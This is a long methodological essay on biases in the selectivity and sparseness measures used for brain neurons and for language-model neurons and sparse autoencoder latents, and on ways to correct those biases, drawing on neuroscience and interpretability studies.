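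Grill-Spector, Sayres and Ress (2006), in *High-resolution imaging reveals highly selective nonface clusters in the fusiform face area*, scanned a region of the human brain that responds strongly to faces and less strongly to objects. They reported that small areas highly selective for faces lay among others highly selective for different categories of object. This challenged the idea that the region consists uniformly of face-selective cells. But they had computed a selectivity index from responses that could fall below baseline. Simmons, Bellgowan and Martin (2007), in *Measuring selectivity in fMRI data*, criticised the measurement, as did Baker and colleagues in a separate reply.

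In an invented example, a small patch of cortex responds at +0.2% to cars and −0.1% to faces, so its index is 0.3/0.1, or 3. Another patch responds at 1.2% to cars and 0.9% to faces. The difference is the same, but the index is 0.3/2.1, or about 0.14. The first patch looks about 20 times as selective because its responses fall on either side of the baseline. A high index is therefore poor evidence of how selective a cluster is. Clusters selective for objects could still exist, since both patches do respond more to cars.

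The networks that Morcos and colleagues studied avoid the problem because they use ReLU, which replaces negative inputs with zero. Many later networks use GELU, which *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (2016) introduced. GELU multiplies its input by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below that input. *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (2026) shows that the outputs of GELU and SiLU are negative for every negative input and approach zero as the input becomes more negative. The lowest output is about −0.17 for GELU and −0.28 for SiLU.

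These values are small, but class averages can be small too. Suppose a GELU neuron outputs 3 on 5% of the inputs in its preferred class and −0.1 on everything else. Its average is 0.055 for the preferred class and −0.1 for the others, so its index is 0.155/(−0.045), or about −3.4. The neuron fires strongly only on inputs in its preferred class, but its index is far below that of a unit that responds identically to everything.

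SwiGLU neurons have no such lower limit, and their negative outputs can be as large as their positive ones. A neuron that outputs +4 for one of 100 classes, −4 for another and 0 for the rest has an index of 1.02, almost the same as a neuron that responds to only one class. This is because the negative response is averaged over 99 classes, which makes it very small.

Differences in resting level can distort a comparison even within one network design. *Activation function optimization method* (2024) used the class selectivity index to compare image classifiers before and after a change of activation function. The change can shift the resting level of every unit, so a difference in the index may not reflect a change in what the units respond to. The paper also reports its result inconsistently, since it concludes in the text that the new function produces more class-specific features but describes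 them as more class-generic in the caption of the same figure.

### Repairing the index

One fix is to put absolute values in the denominator. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) did this in *Feature Contamination*, a study of why networks fail on data unlike their training data. They divided the difference between the highest class average and the mean over all classes by the sum of their absolute values. They applied this index to the GELU outputs in the last block of a vision transformer, among other units, and found higher average selectivity in trained networks than in random ones.

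Absolute values keep the index between 0 and 1, but they don't remove the effect of the resting level. Adding 5 to every response still halves the index of the unit in the table above. Absolute values also make the index exactly 1 whenever the two averages have opposite signs, because the numerator and denominator are then equal. A GELU neuron that averages +0.01 for its top class and −0.01 overall therefore has an index of 1. If training moves more neurons' averages to opposite sides of zero, the mean index rises even if the differences between classes stay small. Zhang and colleagues were looking for asymmetric activation between classes, so some of that shift may be what they wanted to detect, but the index alone doesn't measure its size.

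Another option is to score each pole separately. Reversing the sign of the negative outputs means neither pole can be below zero, so the original index works for both. The SwiGLU neuron with outputs of +4 and −4 becomes two units, each scoring 1 for its own class. Cammarata's estimate that about 90% of neuron poles have one main function depends on this separation. Separate scoring works best when the resting level is close to zero. If a neuron rests at −0.1, its negative pole is active on almost every input, and if it rests at +5, its positive pole still has the original problem.

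The third approach, subtracting the resting level first, addresses the offset directly. The table compares it with the other approaches for four invented units. Each unit gives one response to every input in its preferred class and another to all other inputs.

| Preferred class | Other classes | Original index | Absolute values | Positive pole | Resting level subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
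| 15 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 9 | −1 | 1.25 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | −0.01 | undefined | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −0.05 | −0.15 | −0.5 | 0.5 | no output | 1 |

Subtracting the resting level correctly gives all four units the same score, because each responds differently to just one class. But the resting level is hard to estimate. If we use the average response to the other classes, *O* becomes zero and every unit scores 1, however weak its preference, so we need another estimate. Neuroscientists can record a neuron before a picture appears, but a language model has no equivalent period without a stimulus.

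In *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) subtracted each unit's lowest activation when using an activation function that allows negative outputs. This makes every value nonnegative, but it lets a single extreme input set the baseline. For example, a SwiGLU neuron might output 10 for its preferred class, 0 for nearly everything else, and −20 on one unusual token. Subtracting the minimum turns 10 and 0 into 30 and 20, and the index falls from 1 to 0.2.

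The median is a safer estimate of the resting level for a unit that is at rest on more than half of its inputs. Subtracting it makes lower responses negative, so it is best to then score the positive and negative poles separately. This procedure still fails for units that are active most of the time. The score also omits the size of the response, so the difference between the two averages should accompany the index.

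### Neurons that use both ends of their range

Neurons with high resting rates can respond by firing less, and *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* tested whether such decreases are selective. The researchers recorded from macaque visual areas V1 and V4 while the animals looked at thousands of natural images. They trained a neural network to predict each neuron's responses, kept the 443 V1 and 205 V4 neurons it predicted well, and used it to estimate those neurons' responses to 1.2 million images.

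Neurons with higher baseline rates had less sparse responses. The researchers measured sparseness by skewness, which doesn't change when a constant is added to every response, so the arithmetic effect of a higher baseline cannot explain this result. Among the less sparse neurons, the images that produced the weakest responses resembled one another about as closely as those that produced the strongest. For example, a V1 neuron might fire most to stripes of one orientation and least to stripes with a different orientation or spacing. The same pattern appeared in mice.

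Recorded responses supported the predictions. For the less sparse neurons, the test image with the lowest predicted response usually drove firing below baseline. For the sparse neurons, which could hardly fire below baseline, the model could not identify the least effective image.

In V4, the researchers also tried to predict each neuron's activity from how closely an image resembled its most and least activating images. For less sparse neurons, the two similarities explained 23% of the variance on average, and replacing either set of reference images with random ones made the prediction worse. For sparse neurons, the figure was 13%, and only the most activating images mattered. Both figures are modest and describe responses predicted by the model, but they are good evidence that low firing in the less sparse neurons carries information about the image.

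Such neurons score low on a contrast index. For example, a neuron that fires at 40 for one of 100 classes, at 0 for another and at 20 for the rest has a class selectivity index of 0.34. Subtracting 20 from every response gives a SwiGLU-like neuron with outputs of 20, −20 and 0, which makes the same distinctions but has an index of 1.02. After median subtraction, both poles of both neurons score 1.

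The index (maximum − minimum) ÷ (maximum + minimum), which compares a neuron's largest response with its smallest, would give the first neuron the top score, but it gives almost every other neuron a score near the top too. Lehky and colleagues tried it on their recordings and could not use it, because it was close to 1 for every neuron across the 806 photographs and for every photograph across the neurons.

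With that many pictures, even a broadly tuned neuron is likely to barely respond to at least one. If its responses range from 0.5 to 40 spikes per second, it scores 0.98 regardless of how it responds to the other 804 pictures. The score would be uninformative for an SAE latent, because any latent that is silent on one token and active on another scores exactly 1.

### Training networks for and against selectivity

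Morcos and colleagues tested whether selective units matter to a network by setting the output of one unit at a time to zero and measuring how much the network's performance fell. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the drop in performance was only 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less.

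The resting level could contribute to a negative correlation between selectivity and importance. A unit with a high resting level gets a low index, and switching it off also removes a constant that the next layer depends on, which would make unselective units look more important than they are. However, Morcos and colleagues found that holding units at their mean activation did more damage than setting them to zero. If losing the constant were the main cause of the damage, holding units at their mean should have done less.

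They also found that batch normalisation, which recentres and rescales each unit's values during training, lowered the class selectivity index but raised mutual information. They took this to mean that it encourages units to carry information about several classes. A change in resting levels may explain some of the drop, since it can lower the index without removing any information about the class.

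Switching off a unit in a trained network cannot show whether the network needed selective units to learn. Leavitt and Morcos tested whether selectivity was needed by adding the mean index to the training objective, with a setting that could reward or penalise selectivity. In ResNet18, trained on 200 classes of small photographs, penalising selectivity lowered the mean index from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised test accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. Accuracy was no worse than normal even with the index at 0.12. In a smaller network trained on CIFAR-10, cutting the index by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by only about 2%. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy at every strength they tried.

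Higher resting levels could have lowered the units' index. A unit that outputs 105 for one class and 95 for the rest scores 0.05, whereas one that outputs 10 and 0 scores 1. This was possible in ResNet18, where nearly every unit had a non-zero average activation on nearly every image.

Two of Leavitt and Morcos's checks suggest that a change in resting level does not fully explain the fall in the index. They compared penalised and normal networks using a method that ignores constant offsets, and the networks still differed by more than repeated runs of the same training did. They also searched for the combinations of units with the highest selectivity, after subtracting each combination's minimum. This maximum fell as the penalty grew, although it barely changed in the last two convolutional layers. The penalty therefore did reduce selectivity, but units did not necessarily become twenty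 times worse at separating the classes just because the index fell twentyfold.

They also checked whether rewarded units had reached a high index by going silent on most images. In the CIFAR-10 network, most units still responded to over 80% of images when accuracy had dropped by 5%, so silence could not explain the loss. Some units had stopped responding altogether, but accuracy still collapsed with an activation function that prevents this.

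In a follow-up paper, *On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) tested the same kind of networks on altered images. Penalising selectivity improved accuracy by up to 4% on images with natural kinds of corruption, but it also made the networks easier to fool with adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image designed to cause mistakes.

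These experiments concern image classifiers and their labelled classes, so they don't show that networks can do without monosemantic units. A unit that detects stripes responds to zebras, tigers and deckchairs, so it gets a low class selectivity index even though it represents one concept. More recent work on vision models has used a broader definition. Dravid and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 a composite of images for each neuron, with maps of where the neuron fired, and asked whether a single visual feature explained them all. Their instructions explicitly allow a neuron for striped patterns to count as monosemantic, even if the objects differ.

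## Chance selectivity in units that rarely fire

A unit with no preference will still usually seem to favour some category in a finite sample, because random firings rarely spread evenly across categories. The spread tends to be more uneven when the unit fires less often.

Suppose we sort a set of inputs into 20 equally common categories and measure the selectivity of a unit that fires at random. If the unit fires ten times, its top category usually gets two of the firings, and the other eight are spread over the remaining 19 categories. The class selectivity index, which contrasts the top category with the average of the rest, is then (2 − 0.42)/(2 + 0.42), or 0.65. If the unit fires a thousand times, its top category typically gets about 63 firings, compared with 50 for an even spread, and the index is only 0.12.

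Averaging over many units doesn't remove this error, because chance raises the index of every unit that has no preference. A group of units that rarely fire can therefore have a higher average index than a group that fires often, even when neither group has real preferences.

### Mutual information and the Skaggs index

Mutual information measures how much a unit's response reduces uncertainty about the category of the input. In bits, it is the sum, over every category *s* and response *r*, of

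p(*s*, *r*) × log₂[p(*s*, *r*) ÷ (p(*s*) × p(*r*))]

where p(*s*, *r*) is the share of inputs that belong to category *s* and produce response *r*. If the response has nothing to do with the category, p(*s*, *r*) equals p(*s*) × p(*r*), so every logarithm is zero.

The mutual information between a unit's firing and the input's category depends on how often the unit fires, even if the unit is perfectly selective. A unit that fires on every input in one of 20 equally common categories, and on nothing else, has a mutual information of 0.29 bits per input. Each firing identifies the category and so provides log₂ 20, or 4.3 bits, but only one input in 20 makes the unit fire. If the unit misses half the inputs in its category, each firing still provides 4.3 bits, but the mutual information falls by more than half.

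Skaggs, McNaughton and colleagues (1993), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Deciphering the Hippocampal Code*, proposed a measure of the information in each spike. They wanted it for place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is in a particular place. The Skaggs index is the sum, over all places *i*, of

p*ᵢ* × (*rᵢ* ÷ *r̄*) × log₂(*rᵢ* ÷ *r̄*)

where p*ᵢ* is the share of time the animal spends in place *i*, *rᵢ* is the cell's mean firing rate there, and *r̄* is its mean rate overall. They derived it from mutual information by considering a time interval so short that the cell can spike at most once, and keeping only the largest terms.

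If a cell fires only when a rat is on the left half of a platform, and the rat spends half its time there, each spike carries one bit. A cell that fires only in the southwest quarter carries two bits per spike, or slightly less if it also fires a little elsewhere. Doubling all of a cell's rates doesn't change its bits per spike, so the true index doesn't depend on how active the cell is overall, but an estimate from a limited recording does because measured rates vary by chance.

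### The size of the bias

The average error for a unit with no preference is easy to derive. Suppose it fires *K* times across *S* equally common categories, so we expect *K*/*S* firings in each. Write each actual count as (*K*/*S*) × (1 + *e*), where *e* is the chance deviation. When the deviations are small, the Skaggs index is approximately the mean of *e*² divided by 2 ln 2. Random firing gives *e*² an average of (*S* − 1)/*K*, so

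bias ≈ (*S* − 1) ÷ (2*K* ln 2) bits per firing

With 20 categories, the approximation is about 1.4 bits for ten firings and 0.014 bits for a thousand. The table compares it with the exact average for a unit that fires at random.

| Random firings | Typical count in top category | Class selectivity index | Average Skaggs index (bits) | Approximate bias (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 4.3 | 13.7 |
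| 10 | 2 | 0.65 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 9 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 63 | 0.12 | 0.014 | 0.014 |

The approximation fails when a unit fires only a few times. For one firing, the formula gives 13.7 bits, but the maximum possible with 20 categories is 4.3. For five firings, it gives 2.7 bits instead of 2.2, which is still too high. The good match at ten firings is partly luck, since the formula is slightly too low at 20.

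*Analytical estimates of limited sampling biases in different information measures* (Panzeri and Treves, 1996) gives the more general result for mutual information. With *N* inputs and *R* possible responses, the largest term in the bias is (*S* − 1)(*R* − 1)/(2*N* ln 2) bits per input. An on-off unit has two possible responses, so *R* − 1 is 1. Dividing by the share of inputs on which the unit fires converts bits per input to bits per firing and gives the formula above.

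This version assumes that every category can produce every response. If an on-off unit can fire in only *M* of the categories, the general formula of Panzeri and Treves replaces *S* − 1 with *M* − 1. A unit that can fire in only one category therefore has no bias at this order, however rarely it fires. The bias is largest for units without a preference, so subtracting the same amount from every unit would underestimate the selectivity of the selective ones.

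*Hippocampal Representation of Touch-Guided Behavior in Rats* gives a rule of thumb that the correction should be used only when there are at least two to four times as many trials as categories. With 20 categories, a test on a million tokens easily meets that condition, even if a latent fires only three times. But for information per firing, the relevant count is the number of firings.

### How neuroscientists corrected the bias

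One approach is to calculate the bias and subtract it. Treves and Panzeri (1995), in *The Upward Bias in Measures of Information Derived from Limited Data Samples*, expressed the bias as a series in inverse powers of the sample size. In the later paper, Panzeri and Treves improved the correction by estimating how many responses each stimulus could actually produce. In tests on simulated neurons with 16 stimuli and 16 response levels, the corrected estimates were accurate with about 16 trials per stimulus, whereas uncorrected ones needed about 256 for similar accuracy.

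Another approach is to shuffle the responses across stimuli many times and subtract the average shuffled score. This works for a unit with no preference but overcorrects for a selective one. Suppose a unit fires ten times, always in the same one of 20 categories. Its Skaggs index is 4.3 bits, which is correct. The shuffled firings scatter across many categories and score 1.4 bits on average, so subtraction leaves 2.9 bits.

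Panzeri, Senatore and colleagues (2007) compared several corrections in *Correcting for the sampling bias problem in spike train information measures* and recommended combining a shuffling procedure with one of four others.

Calcium imaging makes the problem worse because it detects neural activity through fluorescence and misses many spikes, which leaves the recorded activity very sparse. Sheintuch, Rubin and Ziv (2022), in *Bias-free estimation of information content in temporally sparse neuronal activity*, used it to record from the hippocampus of nine mice running along tracks. In a 20-minute session, place cells were active in an average of only 27 time bins of 50 milliseconds each. The uncorrected Skaggs index was higher for less active cells, in both real and shuffled data. One cell with no significant place preference scored higher than a more active cell that had one.

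Sheintuch and colleagues developed two corrections that allow for differences in selectivity. The first calculates the real and shuffled scores on part of the recording and again on all of it. Both scores usually fall as data are added. The correction divides the fall in the real score by the fall in the shuffled score, and subtracts that fraction of the shuffled score from the real one. For the unit with all its firings in one category, the real score doesn't fall, so nothing is subtracted.

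The second correction extrapolates the score to an unlimited recording. An older method fits the curve *a* + *b*/*t* + *c*/*t*² to the score at different recording lengths *t* and takes *a* as the true value. That curve goes to infinity as *t* approaches zero. Sheintuch and colleagues instead used *a* + *b*/(1 + *ct*), which stays finite, as the real score must.

All the methods were tested on simulated cells with known true scores. The corrections were also tested on 947 real place cells, by using 20 minutes of data to estimate the score from a two-hour recording.

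| Method | Average error, simulated cells (bits per spike) | Average difference from two-hour score, real cells (bits per spike) |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | +0.26 | — |
| Shuffle subtraction | −0.21 | −0.17 |
| Older extrapolation | +0.18 | +0.09 |
| Scaled shuffle subtraction | −0.04 | −0.05 |
| Bounded extrapolation | −0.05 | −0.04 |

The new methods removed most of the average error, but errors for single simulated cells still had a standard deviation of about 0.27 bits, almost the same as before correction. The methods are therefore better for comparing groups of cells than for ranking cells that fired only a few times.

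Correcting the bias can also reveal a real link with firing rate. Without correction, Sheintuch and colleagues found no relationship between a place cell's peak rate and its information per spike, because the bias had raised the scores of cells that fired less enough to hide it. After either of the new corrections, cells with higher peak rates carried more information per spike. The same was true when they removed spikes at random so that every cell had the same average rate.

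Another common approach is to convert a score to a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds the shuffled average. Souza, Pavão and colleagues (2018), in *On Information Metrics for Spatial Coding*, tested how well different measures matched the accuracy with which a program could work out a rat's position from one cell's firing. In one session, information per spike explained less than 1% of the variation in accuracy between cells, while mutual information explained 67%. After conversion to z-scores, the measures performed similarly.

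Sheintuch and colleagues found that the z-score of information per spike rises with a cell's activity and the length of the recording. More data make a weak preference easier to distinguish from chance, so the z-score rises even if the preference stays the same. Souza and colleagues' test also favours active cells, because a cell that rarely fires provides little data, however specific each spike is. Z-scores are useful for deciding whether a unit has any preference, but they don't measure how selective it is.

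### Firings that come in clusters

The formulas above treat firings as independent, but firings in the same document often aren't. An article about chess may mention rooks 20 times, and a latent that fires on "rook" will fire each time. Those 20 firings give little more evidence about which subjects the latent prefers than one firing would.

Suppose a latent fires 1,000 times, 20 times in each of 50 documents. Every document belongs to one of 20 equally common categories, and the latent has no preference among them. Because firings in the same document share a category, the 1,000 firings behave like 50 independent ones. The top category typically has six documents and therefore 120 firings, so the class selectivity index is 0.44, compared with 0.12 if all 1,000 firings were independent. The bias in information per firing is about 0.27 bits instead of 0.014.

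Real cases are usually less extreme. If each document has *m* firings and the correlation between firings in the same document is *c*, a standard approximation for the effective number of firings is *K*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*c*). With a correlation of only 0.1, the 1,000 firings in the example would count as about 345.

Neural recordings have a similar problem because spikes cluster in time. Skaggs and colleagues tested cells against a control that shifted the whole spike train relative to the rat's positions, which preserves the clusters. Shuffling each time bin separately breaks up the clusters and can make chance scores look less variable than they are. Sheintuch and colleagues found that more cells were classified as place cells when bins were shuffled separately than when the whole spike train was shifted.

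Huang, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Inference of the Encoding of Task States by Individual Neurons*, nevertheless recommend separate shuffling. They compared four shuffling methods on calcium recordings from mice in a maze with open and closed arms, judging them by accuracy and consistency. Their preferred method shuffles calcium events, each of which may already combine several spikes, so some of the clustering may be lost before the shuffle. Language-model activations are not combined in this way. Shuffling the category labels of whole documents would keep each document's firings together.

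Huang and colleagues also excluded neurons with ten or fewer events, which reduces the bias but doesn't eliminate it. A neuron with 11 random events, in a mouse that spends equal time in both kinds of arm, would have an average absolute contrast index of about 0.25. They therefore compared each neuron's score with its own shuffled scores as well.

### Separability scores for sparse autoencoders

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* measures how well a unit's activations separate a set of labelled concepts. The method estimates the distribution of activations for each concept, then computes the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is the entropy of the averaged distribution minus the average entropy of the separate distributions. The separability score is the square root of this divergence, divided by the square root of log₂ *k* for *k* concepts. It is 0 if the distributions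 are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

When the concepts are equally common, the divergence equals the mutual information between concept and activation, so it has the same upward bias. Suppose a latent with no preference fires 100 times across four concepts, and its activations fall into about 20 distinguishable levels. Panzeri and Treves's formula gives a bias of 3 × 19/(200 ln 2), or 0.41 bits. Dividing by log₂ 4 and taking the square root gives a separability score of 0.45. With 10,000 firings, the score would be about 0.05. Smoothing the distributions reduces the number of distinguishable levels, which reduces the bias.

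A special rule also sets the score to 1 whenever all of a unit's activations belong to one concept. A latent that fires only once therefore always scores 1. With four equally common concepts, a latent that fires twice at random has a 25% chance of scoring 1. The paper sets no minimum number of activations for the score and doesn't correct for small counts.

This matters for the paper's main comparison, between SAE latents and the neurons of Gemma-2-2B. On a set of news articles in four categories, the neurons averaged 0.366, while latents from two SAEs averaged 0.650 and 0.709. Latents fire much less often than neurons, so chance raises their scores more. In all five datasets, SAEs of the same size also scored higher when fewer latents were active at a time. The paper attributes this increase to sparsity making concepts more distinct, but part of it could come from having fewer activations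 per latent.

Chance is unlikely to explain all of the SAEs' gain over the neurons. Small counts should matter most in the emotions dataset, which has only 16,000 training examples, but the SAEs gained less there than in any other dataset. Higher separability also correlated with more precise removal of concepts from the model (0.77 across models and datasets). However, the removal experiments excluded a latent for any concept where it was active on fewer than 10% of the inputs, so they give little evidence about the rare latents whose scores chance inflates most.

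Recalculating the scores on half the data would be a simple check. If they rise, the full sample is probably still too small for some latents. Scaled shuffle subtraction could then estimate how much of the difference between SAEs and neurons is real.

### Token entropy and averages by concept

Token entropy measures selectivity for the tokens in a model's vocabulary instead of for concepts. *TopK Language Models* sums a neuron's activation on each token, divides each sum by the neuron's total activation, and calculates the entropy of the resulting shares. The entropy is low if a few tokens account for most of the activation.

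Small samples lower token entropy and so make neurons look more selective. A neuron that fires *K* times at equal strength can't have an entropy above log *K*, whatever it responds to. With 100 firings and the paper's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, that limit is only 44% of the maximum possible entropy. The bias also shrinks slowly because the vocabulary is large. With *S* equal to 32,000, the approximate formula gives a bias of more than one bit until about 23,000 firings. The true bias would be smaller, because many vocabulary tokens are too rare to contribute much.

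The paper compares ordinary language models with ones that keep only 64 activations in most layers and set the rest to zero. Average token entropy was between 6 and 7 in those layers, compared with as much as 9.5 in an ordinary model. The wider of the two sparse models had the lower entropy, but its neurons were also active on only about 3% of tokens, compared with 6% in the narrower one. With enough text, both sets of neurons would fire so often that the bias would hardly matter. The paper sets no minimum count and makes no correction, so the comparison depends on how much text was used.

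Semantic entropy compares the vocabulary tokens with the highest average activations. An average over one or two appearances can be high by luck, so rare tokens can enter this group by chance. The method weights each pair of tokens by the product of their frequencies, which limits the influence of rare ones. But the score is also low when the group is small. If only two tokens qualify, the score can't exceed one bit, even if they have nothing in common. The average scores in the paper were between 3.0 and 4.4 bits.

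Any other score based on a latent's largest average activation across concepts has the same weakness. With 20 equally common concepts, a latent with no preference needs about 1,500 independent firings before its typical class selectivity index falls to 0.1. If it fires on one token in 100,000, that takes about 150 million tokens, and more if its firings are clustered.

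## Population sparseness and units with unequal average rates

Population sparseness is high when a row in the response table is uneven. This can happen because each input activates its own small group of units, which is how researchers often interpret it, or because some units are more active than others on every input.

Lehky and colleagues illustrate this with 100 imaginary neurons. For every picture, the same 99 fire 10 spikes per second and the other fires 100, so the rates carry no information about what the animal is looking at. The mean rate is 10.9 and the mean squared rate is 199, which still gives an activity fraction of 0.60 and a rescaled sparseness of 0.41. The excess kurtosis is 95, the same as for a unit that fires on 1% of inputs, because in both cases one value in 100 differs from the rest.

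Dividing each neuron's responses by that neuron's own mean turns all 100 rates into 1. Rescaled sparseness falls to 0, and kurtosis becomes undefined because the rates no longer vary.

### Dividing by the mean in real recordings

Lehky and colleagues applied this correction to their macaque recordings. Dividing by the mean can't change a neuron's lifetime score, because none of the four formulas they used depends on scale, but it changes the rows because each neuron has a different divisor. The table shows their medians, with the last column calculated from the other three. Their entropy score is based on the distribution of response sizes and differs from the entropy index described earlier.

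| Score | Single neurons | Population | Population after dividing by means | Share of gap removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excess kurtosis | 1.88 | 9.61 | 7.98 | 21% |
| Response entropy | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.37 | 86% |
| Rescaled sparseness | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.36 | 74% |
| Depth of selectivity | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 33% |

By every score, the population was sparser than the single neurons, both before and after the correction. Unequal mean rates account for about three quarters of the gap by rescaled sparseness, but about a fifth by kurtosis.

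Kurtosis probably changes so little because it depends mostly on a row's largest values, and dividing by each neuron's mean creates new large values. A neuron that averages 0.1 spikes per second and fires at 5 spikes per second for one picture gets a value of 50 for that picture. Quiet neurons can therefore replace busy ones as the outliers.

The mean kurtosis is harder to interpret than the median because the paper's numbers conflict. In one passage, dividing by mean rates lowers the mean population kurtosis from 12.51 to 5.31. In another, the corrected mean is 396% above the single-neuron mean of 3.50, which would make it about 17.

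Rescaled sparseness has a different problem, which is that the correction pushes the population score towards the single-neuron score by arithmetic. After division, every neuron has a mean of 1 and a mean squared response of 1/*a*, where *a* is its own activity fraction. If total activity is about the same for every picture, as it was in the uncorrected recordings, then

activity fraction of a row ≈ 1 ÷ (average of 1/*a* over all neurons)

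Suppose half the neurons have a lifetime sparseness of 0.1 and the other half 0.5. Their average is 0.30, and the formula gives a population sparseness of 0.36. Both values nearly match those in the table. The small gap that remains after the correction could therefore come entirely from neurons differing in selectivity, and needn't be evidence of how they work together.

The same arithmetic affects the experiments on anaesthesia. Before calculating population sparseness, Berkes and colleagues divided each unit's responses by their root mean square. This prevents a constantly active unit from making the population look sparse, but it also links the population score to the lifetime scores. The link is looser in their data because each session had only 5 to 11 units and total activity varied from moment to moment. Still, the rise in population sparseness under anaesthesia was not fully independent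 of the rise in lifetime sparseness. Both kinds of sparseness also fell with age in 15 ferrets at ages from eye opening to adulthood.

### Neurons with unequal spread

Neurons can have the same average rate but differ in how much their responses vary around it. Lehky and colleagues found that this variation explained more of the high population kurtosis than the mean rates did.

Suppose 100 neurons all average 10 spikes per second. For each picture, 99 of them fire either 9 or 11, with about half at each rate. The last neuron fires either 0 or 20. Each neuron fires at its lower rate for half the pictures and its higher rate for the other half, so its lifetime excess kurtosis is −2, the lowest possible value. But the last neuron is an outlier for every picture, and the population kurtosis is about 22. Dividing by the means doesn't help, because they are all the same. If we subtract each neuron's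 mean and divide by its standard deviation, every response becomes +1 or −1, and the population kurtosis falls to about −2.

In the recordings, Lehky and colleagues found that removing the most selective 10% of neurons hardly changed population kurtosis, but removing the 10% with the widest range of responses lowered it sharply. They had subtracted spontaneous activity first, so differences in resting level did not cause the drop. Dividing each neuron's responses by their standard deviation lowered population kurtosis below the single-neuron value, even though the neurons still had different means and selectivities.

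A simulation gave the same pattern. Each model neuron's responses were drawn from a gamma distribution with its own shape and scale, and population sparseness exceeded single-neuron selectivity. Dividing each neuron's responses by their mean had little effect, but dividing them by their standard deviation removed the excess. When all the model neurons had the same distribution, the two measures were within 2% of each other.

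Whether to remove differences in spread depends on the question. Differences in mean rate carry no information about the picture, but a neuron with a wide range may send a stronger signal to the cells it connects to, and dividing by the standard deviation would hide that. The division is reasonable for testing whether different pictures activate different neurons, but less so for measuring how unevenly activity is distributed across neurons.

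### Pseudosparseness

Comparing rows with one another shows more directly whether different inputs activate different units. Lehky, Tanaka and Sereno (2021), in *Pseudosparse neural coding in the visual system of primates*, defined the pseudosparseness index as the correlation between the population's responses to two stimuli, averaged over all pairs of stimuli. The index is 0 if the responses to different stimuli are unrelated, and 1 if the same neurons are always the most active, by the same relative amounts, as in the example of the 99 neurons and the one.

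They calculated the index for 15 sets of recordings from seven areas of macaque cortex, and it ranged from 0.59 to 0.98. In one set, 66 neurons in the primary visual cortex responded to 416 striped patterns and 540 natural images. The index was 0.78 for both kinds of picture. The neurons' average responses to the patterns correlated at 0.987 with their average responses to the natural images, so the most active neurons were almost the same for both.

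The highest values came from experiments with only eight shapes or eight locations. In one of these, neurons in an area of the parietal cortex had an index of 0.98 for shapes but 0.59 for locations. Inferotemporal neurons showed the reverse, with 0.82 for shapes and 0.94 for locations. The index therefore depends partly on whether the stimuli vary in a feature that affects the neurons' responses, as well as on the neurons' firing rates.

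A model in the same paper helps to separate these causes. Each model neuron has a preferred point in a space of possible stimuli, a gain that multiplies its response, and a baseline added to that response. The index was 0.74 when baselines varied between neurons. Giving every neuron the same baseline lowered it to 0.33, and choosing more varied stimuli lowered it further. The index depended on how much the baselines varied, and raising or lowering them all together made little difference.

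We can treat each response as the neuron's average plus a part that depends on the stimulus. If that part is unrelated from one stimulus to the next, the index is the share of a row's variance that comes from the neurons' averages. An index of 0.8 then means that 80% of the variance between neurons would be there whatever the stimulus.

A high index doesn't prove that a high sparseness score is false, however. If the two parts are independent and the index is *c*, then

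row kurtosis = *c*² × (kurtosis of the averages) + (1 − *c*)² × (kurtosis of the stimulus-dependent part)

With an index of 0.8, the weights are 0.64 and 0.04, so the row's kurtosis depends mostly on how the average rates are distributed. If a few neurons have far higher averages than the rest, they can make the population look sparse even when the stimulus-dependent part is not. If the averages follow a bell curve, they add nothing to the kurtosis, and a stimulus-dependent part with a kurtosis of 10 would give a row kurtosis of only 0.4, which would hide the sparse code.

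Lehky and colleagues also argue that high pseudosparseness means the population carries less information. This is true when the index is 1, because every stimulus then gives the same response. But adding a different constant to each neuron's rate raises the index without removing any information, unless the higher rates bring more noise. The index measures how similar the responses are, and two similar responses can still be easy to tell apart if the neurons are reliable.

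The index depends less on the number of neurons than kurtosis does. In the striped-pattern experiment, kurtosis was 2.2 for the population of 66 neurons and averaged −0.7 for populations of ten. The index was 0.78 for the larger population and 0.72 for the smaller ones. However, the index should be computed from uncorrected responses, because subtracting each neuron's mean, or dividing by it, removes the stable differences that the index is meant to detect and pushes it close to zero.

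### Image networks with the opposite pattern

Tripp (2016), in *Similarities and differences between stimulus tuning in the inferotemporal visual cortex*, repeated the inferotemporal comparison in two image classifiers, AlexNet and VGG-16. The networks saw approximately the same 806 pictures as the monkeys. Tripp selected the 674 units with the highest peak activations in each of the last three layers, to match the number of neurons in the recordings.

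Population kurtosis was similar to that of the cortex, but single-unit kurtosis was higher than population kurtosis in every layer, the reverse of the result in monkeys. Tripp traced this to some units that were very rarely active, while the rest were active more often than average.

This is the frequency effect that makes rarely active units score high on lifetime sparseness. A unit that responds to only one picture in 806 has an excess kurtosis of about 800. One such unit raises the average over 674 units by 1.2, and ten raise it by 12, regardless of how the other units respond. The reversal may therefore reflect a small group of nearly silent units rather than a general difference in how the networks represent objects. Medians would be less affected.

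Choosing units by their peak activation also makes the comparison uneven. Lehky and colleagues kept every neuron they could record stably, whereas Tripp's rule favours units with large outputs, including units that are silent except for one strong response.

Tripp attributes the high population sparseness in cortex to unequal mean rates. But Lehky and colleagues' results point to unequal spread, since dividing responses by the mean rates left most of the excess kurtosis.

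### Active latents and latents that are always on

For sparse autoencoders, the usual measure of population sparseness is the number of latents active on each token. A smaller number means sparser activity, but the count doesn't show whether the active latents differ from token to token.

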